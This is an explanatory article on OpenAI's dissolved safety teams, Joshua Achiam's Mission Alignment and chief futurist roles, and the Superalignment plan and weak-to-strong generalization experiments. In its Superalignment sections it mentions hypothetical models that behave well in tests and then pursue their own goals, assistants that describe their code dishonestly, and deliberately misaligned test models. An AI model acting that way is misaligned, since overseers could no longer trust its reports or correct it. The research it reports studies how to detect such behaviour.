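# OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and the company's other dissolved safety teams

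## What kinds of safety team has OpenAI had?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has over the past few years run several teams whose job was to make artificial intelligence safe in some sense. It has dissolved three of them: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in early 2026. The Financial Times reported that a fourth, Preparedness, was dissolved in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. Dissolving a team means ending it as a named unit, whatever happens to its members and their work.

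Press accounts often treat these closures as a series but disagree about which teams belong in it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026) counted Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. It left out Mission Alignment, which had ended about six months earlier. In July, Gizmodo had included Mission Alignment in its own list and guessed that it was the successor to Superalignment. Much of the confusion arises because "safety" at OpenAI covers jobs that have little to do with one another.

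### AGI, alignment and the company's mission

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) found that an earlier wording in the company's tax filings included the word "safely". AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The term suggests a sharper line than there probably is, and Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, called it overloaded and too binary in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He used "ready for AGI" to mean being able to develop, release and govern increasingly capable systems safely and to general benefit.

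Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This works only to the extent that the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so existing techniques would not work on those systems. It said the company did not yet have a solution.

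A model can be well aligned in this sense and still do harm, for example by faithfully helping a user break into a bank's computers. Even a model that is harmless in itself can put large numbers of people out of work. Alignment is therefore only one part of achieving the mission.

OpenAI's legal structure affects who is responsible for that mission. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it completed a recapitalization that exchanged the old ownership rights for ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the for-profit, now OpenAI Group. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Although it holds a minority of the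 shares, the foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. It also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, the board-level body that oversees safety practices across the company.

### Four kinds of work under one name

Superalignment researched how to control future AI systems. It started in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. As part of the plan, the researchers would deliberately train a misaligned model, one that pursues something other than what its makers want, and then check whether their methods could detect the misalignment. Such an experiment would not make the current version of ChatGPT safer, and OpenAI described the new team's work at the time as an addition to its existing efforts on current models.

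The Preparedness team measured dangerous capabilities. Such tests check, for example, whether a model knows enough to help a novice make a chemical weapon, or whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network without help. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* listed four initial areas: individually tailored persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the ability of a model to copy itself and adapt without human help. The team's first head, the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry, told a forum of the US Senate that the aim was to move discussion of catastrophe from hypothetical scenarios to measurement. His *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) also described a separate effort to look for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had yet thought to track.

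Under the rules that OpenAI (2025) set out for an AI summit in Paris, the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower. A team that makes these measurements can therefore delay a product, at least on paper, while a team doing long-range research ordinarily cannot.

Making current products safe is the most familiar of the four jobs and the one that users encounter. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes two such measures, filters that scan text, images and audio for child sexual abuse material, and a router that passes the sensitive part of a conversation to a different model when there are signs of acute distress. Safety Systems, an organization rather than a single small team, does most of this work. In late 2023, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*,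 its tasks included protecting users' privacy and keeping language models from giving out false information. A later job advertisement, OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, defined its purpose more broadly, as the safety, robustness and reliability of models and of their use in the real world. Other groups also contribute. For example, platform safety teams write the usage policies.

The remaining teams studied AI's effects on society or the company's own conduct toward its mission. AGI Readiness studied the effects on society. It advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the outside world could cope with more powerful systems, and it included a group of economic researchers until shortly before OpenAI dissolved the team.

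The Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, helped explain OpenAI's mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. In the week of the recapitalization, for instance, Achiam and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the new structure to members of the company's online forum, and OpenAI posted a summary of the event on the forum's site.

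The Mission Alignment team's name can be mistaken for that of a technical alignment research team, and reports describe its work differently. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, used OpenAI's own phrase about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical alignment research. But OpenAI had alignment researchers elsewhere, and their research continued after Mission Alignment ended in February 2026. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, included an alignment team when he listed the company's safety groups in court that May, during the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

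The four kinds of work overlap. In December 2023 OpenAI divided its safety teams by the maturity of the models they worked on: Safety Systems for current models, Preparedness for the most advanced new ones, and Superalignment for future superintelligence. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* reproduced that scheme, which leaves out research on society. Yet Brundage says the policy teams he led also did very practical work. They started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders attack a model to expose its weaknesses, and drove the first several system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model.

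OpenAI has also changed its view, or at least its emphasis, on how work on current systems relates to the safety of future ones. The 2023 announcement said that existing methods would fail on much smarter systems and that new breakthroughs were necessary. A later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, treats AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If the later view is right, some of the work on today's products also helps make future systems safe, so a company loses a good deal less by giving up a separate team for the distant problem than it would if the 2023 view were right.

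### What can happen when a team ends

When a company dissolves a team, the headline is the same whether the team's members leave, continue their work elsewhere in the company, or move to different work there, and whether or not the team's work stops. One closure can have several of these results.

Fortune (2024) reported in August of that year that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. The count covered more than one team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the exits as people "individually giving up" rather than as anything coordinated, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to a dissolution. The departures are still a loss, because researchers take with them whatever they never wrote down, and a project can slow greatly even if it keeps its name and budget. But someone who leaves may do useful work elsewhere with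 more freedom to publish, which was one of Brundage's reasons for leaving.

A move does the least harm when people keep their work. AGI Readiness's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved as a group to work under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and kept the same subject. Little is lost at first in such a move, though a new manager may want different studies over time.

Cases where people stay with the company but do something else are harder to judge. Headcount does not fall, and the company can truthfully announce that everyone has a new role, even though the old task has lost its staff. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news, reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams, and the company confirmed the reassignment to Ropek. The transfer alone doesn't show whether the seven continued their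 work under other managers or stopped doing it. The same uncertainty applies to Superalignment, which was to be "folded into broader research efforts", in the words of Fortune (2024), citing a Bloomberg report of 17 May.

Sometimes the work simply stops. If the problem is still unsolved, this is the most serious outcome, and it is the hardest to see from outside because it can happen without any resignations. It could happen to Preparedness's search for unknown unknowns. In August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. A danger that nobody has identified belongs to none of those three subjects. Jain may well have assigned the search to someone, but if not, it would lapse without anyone having decided to end it. Stopping work is not always a loss,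 since some projects are finished or turn out to be useless.

When AGI Readiness was dissolved, its leader, Brundage, left and its economists moved together. Brundage wrote that the rest of the team would be "distributed among other teams" but, as Meyer (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, he did not specify how. He was also arranging to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then building. Mission Alignment lasted only until early 2026, so finding out what became of those projects requires tracing them through two dissolutions.

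Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. By his account, not all of that research stopped, but "some" could mean most of it or very little. The total of 200 includes both people who filter harmful images and people who study systems that nobody has built, so it could rise even in a year when one of the four kinds of work disappeared.

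### The four teams at a glance

The table is current as of December 2026. Most of its dates come from announcements or press reports and can differ by days or weeks from the date of the change itself. Platformer, for instance, wrote in February 2026 only that Mission Alignment had ended "in recent weeks". OODA Loop's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI builds new team to check AI risks* dates the start of Preparedness to 25 October 2023.

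| Team | Founded | Ended | Size, where known | Leader | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 5 July 2023 | 17 May 2024 (reported) | – | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Research on controlling future systems |
| AGI Readiness | Before October 2024 | 23 October 2024 (announced) | – | Miles Brundage | Effects on society; readiness of OpenAI and the world for AGI |
| Mission Alignment | 25 September 2024 (announced) | Early 2026 (reported 11 February) | 7 (Platformer); 6 to 7 (Data Phoenix) | Joshua Achiam | The company's own mission |
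| Preparedness | October 2023 (announced) | **Disputed.** The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026; OpenAI denied this on 18 August 2026 | – | Aleksander Mądry at first; Dylan Scandinaro from February 2026 | Measuring dangerous capabilities |

TNW notes that both sides of the dispute over Preparedness describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The two sides disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

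## What did the Mission Alignment team do, and what happened to it in February 2026?

On 25 September 2024, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced her resignation. Two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, resigned the same day. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, reported that Altman called the departures amicable and uncoordinated but told staff he would not "pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt". Altman also posted his letter to staff on X, where he announced new roles for six other people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*. Joshua Achiam, until then a research scientist, became head of mission alignment.

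Hetzner's article the next morning doesn't mention Achiam, which is understandable given who was leaving. OpenAI had lost Sutskever in May, and another cofounder, John Schulman, had just gone to its rival Anthropic. The company was also planning to remove its nonprofit's control and seeking new money at a reported valuation of $150 billion. A company in that position might understandably want someone whose whole job was the mission.

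Altman wrote that Achiam would work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right", so that OpenAI would be "in a place to succeed at the mission". This vague mandate is about the company and doesn't cover the behavior of AI models. It also describes one person's role. The team came afterwards, and Achiam was still building it a month later, when Brundage left.

Achiam came to the job from technical safety research. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the transcript of a talk to the company's online forum, describes how that happened. Achiam studied physics and aerospace engineering, hoping to see faster-than-light travel, then decided that AI might help solve such problems and took a doctorate at Berkeley, researching reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017, stayed as a research scientist and produced teaching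 material, including a course called Spinning Up in Deep RL.

Over the years Achiam came to think that some questions about safety have no algorithmic answer. Whether a system is safe, he thought, depends partly on which risks people are willing to accept, and engineers can't work that out alone. People have to say what they feel good and bad about and turn that into specifications they agree on before engineers can build them into the technology. This view naturally leads to spending less time on training methods and more on talking to people outside the field, which is roughly what his new job involved.

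### What the team worked on

Most of what outsiders know about the team's work comes from OpenAI's own events. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a transcript of the conversation in which Achiam and Kwon explained the recapitalization. The host, Natalie Cone, told forum members that Achiam's team led much of the work they had taken part in. She also mentioned the team's collaboration with philanthropists and a recent meeting with university faculty.

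Achiam said OpenAI had consulted a commission on what its own nonprofit should become and had held the 1,000 Nonprofit Jam, an event in many cities where charities tried out AI tools. Achiam recalled educators who used AI to prepare teaching materials and, less clearly, someone who used it to research overfishing in a place that depended on fishing. OpenAI was also talking to large philanthropies about where AI could do the most good. Achiam said "we" throughout, so it isn't always clear which projects were the team's and which were the company's.

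Achiam's job as head of mission alignment also included defending OpenAI. At the same event, held during the most contested week of the company's restructuring, he argued that the new structure kept the company bound to its mission because directors on the Safety and Security Committee could consider only the mission when deciding on safety standards and releases. "Critics think we're not sincere, but we are in fact totally sincere," he said. Outsiders have reason to discount that a little, since he was an employee with a large shareholding.

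Achiam said in the February 2026 talk that leading mission alignment had involved three subjects: what AI might do to international security, how philanthropies could use AI to help people, and which new kinds of risk might fall outside current safety frameworks. The last is the closest the team's known work comes to safety research in the usual sense. It resembles the search for "unknown unknowns" that Mądry described for Preparedness in 2023. Achiam mentioned it only in passing, so it is hard to tell whether it was a research program or a topic that one person thought about.

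The team was also supposed to make sure OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix, whose account fits Altman's original description. As chief futurist, Achiam described a more modest role: trying to take part in the company's discussions about how its technology would appear in the world, and giving "my two cents" for the public interest. None of these accounts includes a decision that the team changed or delayed. Such advice seldom leaves a public trace, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that the team had no influence, but there is no positive evidence that it had any.

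### How the descriptions of its job changed

Achiam's profile on the OpenAI forum described the role as supporting the organization in "defining and evangelizing the mission". Defining a mission is a substantial power if it means deciding what the mission requires when a profitable product conflicts with it. Platformer's summary mentions only the evangelizing, describing a team that OpenAI created to promote its stated mission.

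By February 2026 OpenAI's description of the team was still narrower. A spokesperson called Mission Alignment "a support function" that explained the mission and "the impact of AI" to employees and the public, whereas Altman had described its job sixteen months earlier as getting the company right. The spokesperson's full statement appears in English in *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), a profile of Achiam by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

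The team probably did a good deal of communication and some research on AI's effects, while its original work of looking after the company's conduct either faded or continued out of public view. The forum events look like efforts to help employees and the public understand "the impact of AI", as the later description says. Achiam's three subjects fit that description less well, because asking which dangers the current safety rules miss goes beyond helping people understand, unless "the impact of AI" is read very broadly. OpenAI also had a reason to describe the team modestly, since it had just closed it.

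Much of the press described the team very differently. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that OpenAI formed it to ensure that its models "remained safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". On that basis, Panda called the closure the second time OpenAI had disbanded "a core safety-focused unit". If this were correct, the news would have been much worse, because OpenAI would have broken up the team that studies whether its models do what they are supposed to do.

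### The alignment researchers were a different group

OpenAI uses the phrase about safe and trustworthy systems to describe a different team, its Alignment team, in the job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment*. A jobs board carried the same wording in an OpenAI advertisement for that team. Ropek and Panda both applied the phrase to Mission Alignment. Most likely someone looked up OpenAI's "alignment team" and applied its recruiting text to the wrong group, and other outlets repeated the mistake.

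The advertisement described technical research, which has almost nothing in common with a nonprofit jam. OpenAI wanted people with a doctorate or equivalent experience who could turn an unclear question about a model's behavior into an experiment. The hires would design tests of how well a model follows human intent, including when someone is trying to make it misbehave. They would also look for patterns in how alignment changes with computing power, data, or an adversary's resources, and develop ways for people to supervise models doing work too complicated to check directly.

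Kolter's testimony in May indicated that this team still existed after February. Another advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, describes the team's purpose as making sure that increasingly capable systems follow human intent, avoid catastrophic behavior and stay controllable. OpenAI also supports such research elsewhere. It announced a $7.5 million grant to a fund, The Alignment Project, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a messy reorganization. This was separate from the end of Mission Alignment six months earlier.

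People had been confusing the two groups since Achiam's appointment. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a blog post about the new head of mission alignment, opens with an apology for misidentifying him the week before as the head of alignment. The writer then apologizes for an error they considered more serious, which was presenting some of Achiam's old comments as a lecture telling effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, that the risk from misaligned AGI was not real.

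Those comments understandably alarmed people who thought Achiam was about to run alignment research. According to 爱范儿, Achiam had once put the probability of everyone dying within ten years at one in a million. Achiam had also written that nobody who gave AGI a 5 to 10 percent chance of promptly and deliberately killing everyone in that time was thinking soberly. In March 2023 Achiam attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, for rhetoric that Achiam considered a call to extreme violence. Yet Achiam supported safety work and regulation, and objected mainly to safety advocates who claimed the moral high ground. Such views matter less in someone who runs workshops for charities than they would in someone who decides what alignment researchers study, but they may help explain why some safety advocates never saw Mission Alignment as theirs.

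### The end of the team

Platformer broke the news on 11 February 2026, some weeks after the fact. OpenAI had made no announcement of its own about the closure.

The best estimate is that the team lasted about sixteen months. It was announced in September 2024, and Platformer reported its closure sixteen and a half months later, but it had actually ended somewhat earlier, perhaps in January. Some reports say it lasted eighteen months, but that would run to late March 2026, well after its closure was in the news. The team actually worked together for less than sixteen months, because Achiam had not yet assembled it when it was announced.

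OpenAI confirmed the report and, according to Data Phoenix, attributed the change to the routine reorganizations of a fast-moving company. A spokesperson said the members had moved to different roles doing similar work, but did not disclose which roles. The spokesperson called Mission Alignment a "project" and ended the statement with, "That work continues throughout the organization."

This is believable for part of the work without further evidence. Both of Achiam's forum events had hosts from OpenAI's Global Affairs staff, and the same department publishes a newsletter about the company's thinking on AI, so it was already helping to explain the mission to the public before the team closed. The brief that Altman gave Achiam in 2024, to work across the company and see whether the pieces fit the mission, is harder to divide among many people. It is a recognizable job when one person holds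 it, but if it belongs to everyone "throughout the organization", it is unclear who would notice if nobody was doing it.

It is unclear where the members went. Neither Data Phoenix nor Panda names anyone on the team except Achiam, so an outsider can't trace the others to their new posts and check whether they do similar work there. OpenAI could resolve this by listing the teams they joined. Whether the explanation holds up also depends on what happened to the company's other safety teams, before and after.

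### What a chief futurist does

Achiam's new title became public the same day in a newsletter from OpenAI's Global Affairs department. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam wrote that his goal was to support OpenAI's mission "by studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He mentioned his previous role in a line of biography but did not say that the team had ended.

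Achiam had one named colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. They planned to publish ideas and research, and to consult experts through the forum. In the talk two weeks later, Achiam called the role "novel and experimental" and said he hoped to publish a piece about every two weeks on AI's social, economic, scientific or security effects.

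The announcement named two main themes. One was the unexpected ways in which AI might interact with world events or with progress in other sciences. Achiam's example was the World Wide Web, whose inventors were not thinking about firearms or spy satellites. Yet the web and the technologies that followed let people download designs for 3D-printed guns and let private firms obtain satellite images that only militaries used to have. On this view, a futurist should look for similar effects of AI before they happen.

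The other theme was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. Models that think for longer usually answer hard questions better. Achiam thought this had large consequences for markets and for rivalry between countries, and used chess to explain why. A program that looks ten moves ahead will probably always beat one that looks five ahead. Similarly, if governments come to rely on AI for strategic advice, a country with far more computing power may be able to out-plan its opponent. Countries then have a reason to match or exceed one another's computing power, and a country that falls far behind may feel threatened. Achiam compared this with the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists had to work out how nuclear-armed states could back away from a crisis, and called for similar research on AI.

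The chess comparison is helpful but probably overstates the effect. In chess both sides see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas much of what decides a conflict between states is hidden or depends on luck, so extra thinking may help much less. Achiam did say that more research and development would be needed before models could turn very long thinking into better results.

Achiam's first work in the new role was a paper on international security, written with Pruet and others at OpenAI, including Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, summarized it in the same newsletter. Governments usually handle risks such as nuclear escalation and cyberattack separately, but AI affects all of them. Experts also disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. The paper's main claim, in Baker's summary, is that this uncertainty is itself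 dangerous, because a wider range of plausible futures gives states more room to miscalculate.

Baker concluded that governments should not wait for clarity, because rivals already using AI will learn faster. Baker also warned that the gap between what AI systems can do and how institutions use them could upset the balance between states if it closed suddenly. The point about miscalculation is reasonable, though the advice to adopt AI early also suits a company that sells it.

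The paper is evidence that some of the Mission Alignment work continued, at least for a while. International security was on Achiam's list of subjects from that period, and two people kept working on it under the new title. The newsletter doesn't mention any attempt to keep OpenAI's own conduct in line with the mission, which Altman had originally asked for.

*OpenAI权力洗牌* ("OpenAI's Power Reshuffle"; 徐, 2026), a Chinese article, cites Silicon Valley analysts who described Achiam's new post as a promotion in name only, an advisory position that no longer came with a veto over the business. The post is advisory, but "no longer" implies that Achiam had a veto before, and no description of the old job includes one. In October 2025 Achiam had said that final authority over safety lay with the nonprofit's board committee. In February Achiam lost a staff of about six and a position with some claim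 on the rest of the company.

### The trial and Achiam's departure

In May 2026 Achiam testified in Oakland, California, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He described a farewell speech that Musk gave to 50 or 60 employees in February 2018, when Musk was leaving OpenAI's board. Achiam, then a recent hire, objected that Musk's plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded like an unsafe and reckless race. Musk "snapped and called me a jackass", Achiam told the court. Musk's lawyer suggested that Musk had only wanted to push a young employee out of a comfort zone, but Achiam disagreed and said Musk was simply upset at the challenge.

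Colleagues had marked the occasion by giving Achiam a small golden statue of the rear half of a donkey, with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety. According to 爱范儿, the colleagues were David Luan and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyer tried to put the statue into evidence, but the judge said "I don't want it", and the jury never saw it.

The episode is good evidence that Achiam was willing to challenge a powerful person about safety in 2018, but it doesn't show what Mission Alignment achieved. OpenAI, which offered the evidence in court, had closed Achiam's team three months earlier. Achiam also testified to having sold at least $10 million of OpenAI stock and to still holding tens of millions of dollars' worth. That strong financial interest in the company's success is a reason for caution about the favorable things Achiam said about it as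 an employee.

In early July Achiam told colleagues about the decision to leave, about nine years after arriving as an intern and less than five months after becoming chief futurist. Achiam explained in a public farewell letter that the world was now "in on the secret", and that it felt possible to work on the mission "from outside the walls of a frontier lab". Achiam had not decided what to do next but intended to keep working toward the same vision.

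Achiam's letter does not explain the secret. 爱范儿 guesses, among other things, that OpenAI had become an ordinary technology company on its way to the stock market, or that standing up for safety inside a company was getting harder. Given what Achiam had been saying in public, he more likely meant that few people believed AGI was close in 2017 but many did by 2026, so a person no longer had to be inside a lab to work on its consequences. Brundage gave a similar reason, among others, for leaving. On this reading, the secret is not a complaint about OpenAI, although people who still own a lot of a company's stock rarely put complaints in a farewell letter. Axios later listed Achiam's exit among a run of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, along with that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

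### Strategic Futures

By the time Achiam's departure became public, OpenAI had hired Dean Ball to lead a new team with some of the same interests. Ball had been a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, as The Next Web (2026) noted, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He announced the move on 18 June and was due to start on 6 July.

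In the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026), Ball described Strategic Futures as a small team that would shape frontier AI policy and report to Kwon. It would cover catastrophic risk, the effect of AI on jobs, self-improving AI systems, and relations between the leading labs, governments and society. It would work with technical staff, lawyers and the Preparedness team on proposals for legislation and on governance inside OpenAI. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), Ball called the frontier lab "a new kind of institution under the sun" and said the chance to shape it was part of the attraction. Kwon told Axios that OpenAI would not always agree with Ball, and called that a good thing.

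徐 discusses Ball's arrival alongside Achiam's exit and reports industry observers' view that idealists concerned with safety were losing ground to people who know how to deal with Washington. Nothing in the public accounts shows that one move caused the other, though the timing is suggestive. Ball's appointment became public about three weeks before the news about Achiam. The contrast between an idealist and an operator also doesn't fit the two jobs very well. Achiam's first project as chief futurist was a paper about national power, written with the company's policy staff, while catastrophic risk was first on Ball's list.

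Strategic Futures is closer to the chief futurist's office than to the Mission Alignment team. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* compares the team to "an internal think tank" that studies how advanced AI could reshape institutions and society over the long term. That description would also fit Achiam's work with Pruet. The main addition is that Ball's team would draft proposals for legislation, which brings it nearer to lobbying than Achiam's plan to give policymakers information.

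Any overlap with Mission Alignment lies in the internal half of Ball's brief. A team that helps design governance within the lab, has access to executives and reports to the chief strategy officer could do some of what Altman asked of Achiam in 2024, and might have more influence. But governance means rules and procedures, and Altman had also spoken of culture. Ball's announcement assigns the team no role in explaining the mission to employees or in the work with charities and philanthropists that took up much of Achiam's time.

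The job advertisement is also less explicit than Ball about internal governance. Most of the tasks it lists concern research, publications and events, and it describes the team's internal role mainly as cooperation with other departments. OpenAI lists the post under Global Affairs, the department whose staff hosted Achiam's forum talks.

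## Why did the Superalignment team end in 2024?

The Superalignment team lasted a little over ten months. It was a technical research team with one problem to solve, a four-year deadline and a public promise of computing power. Four months after it ended, Altman put Achiam in charge of mission alignment. Achiam's group had little in common with Superalignment, though Gizmodo later guessed that it was the team's successor.

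### The problem and the plan

Superalignment worked on the problem that human feedback fails once people can no longer judge a model's answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the team's best-known paper, gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether the assistant was describing it honestly, or whether it was safe to run. If reviewers approve code because it looks fine, training will favor code that looks fine to them, whether or not it is.

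OpenAI wanted to solve this problem for superintelligence, meaning systems much more capable than AGI, which it thought could arrive within the decade. It chose this harder target because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop. It planned to build what it called a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research, and run it with vast amounts of computing power. People would have to align only this first system, and they might be able to check its work because it would be about as capable as they are. The system would then help align more capable ones.

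To train such a system on tasks that people find hard to judge, the team planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. It also planned to study generalization, or how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that they can't. To find out whether the training had worked, the team would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside the model's network. Finally, it would use the deliberately misaligned models described earlier to test whether those checks could catch a real problem.

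The weak point in this plan is the first automated researcher. Human experts often disagree about whether a piece of alignment research is good, so a slightly misaligned system could produce flawed work that its successors would build on. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, since it required a solution to come with evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved. The deadline was July 2027.

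AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike's remark that most of the company's previous alignment team had joined the Superalignment team. The older team was already trying to train AI systems to do alignment research, so the new plan partly continued its work. Because OpenAI had put most of its existing alignment researchers into one unit, the later decision to close that unit was more significant than ending a side project would have been.

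### The promise of 20%

Experiments on large models use the same scarce chips that a company needs to train and run its products, so OpenAI promised the new effort a share of its computing power, or "compute". It worded the promise in two slightly different ways on the same page. Near the top, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20% "over the next four years", this time for the problem of superintelligence alignment. It then called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

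The commitment looked extraordinary at the time. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% of compute was "not a small amount". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later put the commitment's potential value at more than a billion dollars in a New Yorker investigation of Altman.

*Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) also describes how the team came about. In late 2022 Altman emailed a Berkeley doctoral student who had just co-written a paper about models that behave well in tests and then pursue their own goals once released. Altman said he was thinking of committing a billion dollars to the problem, possibly as a prize for researchers around the world. The student took leave to join OpenAI. By the spring of 2023 Altman had stopped talking about a prize and was arguing for a team inside the company. Leike told the reporters that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". That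 is a rather cynical description from the team's leader, though he gave it after leaving.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

No one can yet run an experiment in which people supervise a superintelligence, so Burns and colleagues had a small, weak AI model supervise a large, strong one. The weak model stands in for the human, and the strong model for the system that is smarter than its supervisor.

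The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label a fresh set of examples. Because the model was weak, many of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a strong model on those flawed labels and tested it.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers. Its score served as the ceiling, an estimate of how well the strong model could do the task with perfect supervision.

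If the strong model simply learns to copy its supervisor, mistakes included, it will end up no better than the supervisor. But a large model has already picked up a great deal from the text it first trained on. It may have a good internal sense of what makes a review positive or a chess move strong, and then the labels only have to point it to the right task. In that case it could do better than the labels it learned from. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization and measured it as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

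PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (ceiling score − weak score)

As a made-up example, suppose two models must judge whether product reviews are positive. The weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 90% right when it trains on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has gained 15 of the 30 percentage points between those scores, so the PGR is 0.5. A score of 60% would give a PGR of 0, and 90% would give 1.

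The team ran this experiment with a family of models that shared GPT-4's general design. The largest used roughly ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, a task taken from ChatGPT's training, and 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense.

On the language questions, the strong models almost always beat their supervisors. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at about the level of the much older GPT-2. The researchers then also rewarded the strong model during training for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the invented example, the share of reviews the model got right would rise from 67.5% to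 about 84%.

On chess puzzles, the strong models recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. They did better when the researchers used a chain of models, in which each model labeled puzzles for a slightly larger one. This resembles the team's overall plan, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. However, the same method helped only a little on the language questions in early tests and not at all on the ChatGPT task.

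The ChatGPT task was the most relevant to alignment, and its results were the worst. It involved a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. OpenAI uses its scores to train ChatGPT, so its mistakes affect how ChatGPT behaves. The strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

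They also found that strong models learn some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the errors in the supervisor's labels. Stopping training when accuracy peaks would help, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, which a human supervising a superintelligence wouldn't have.

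More encouragingly, larger models copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, but this may not hold when humans supervise a superintelligence. A small model's mistakes are peculiar and perhaps hard to imitate, while a future system will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a human would say, including the mistakes. The models in the experiment were also tested mostly on things people had already written about, an advantage that a superintelligence may lack. The researchers acknowledged both problems and called their methods proofs of concept rather than practical solutions.

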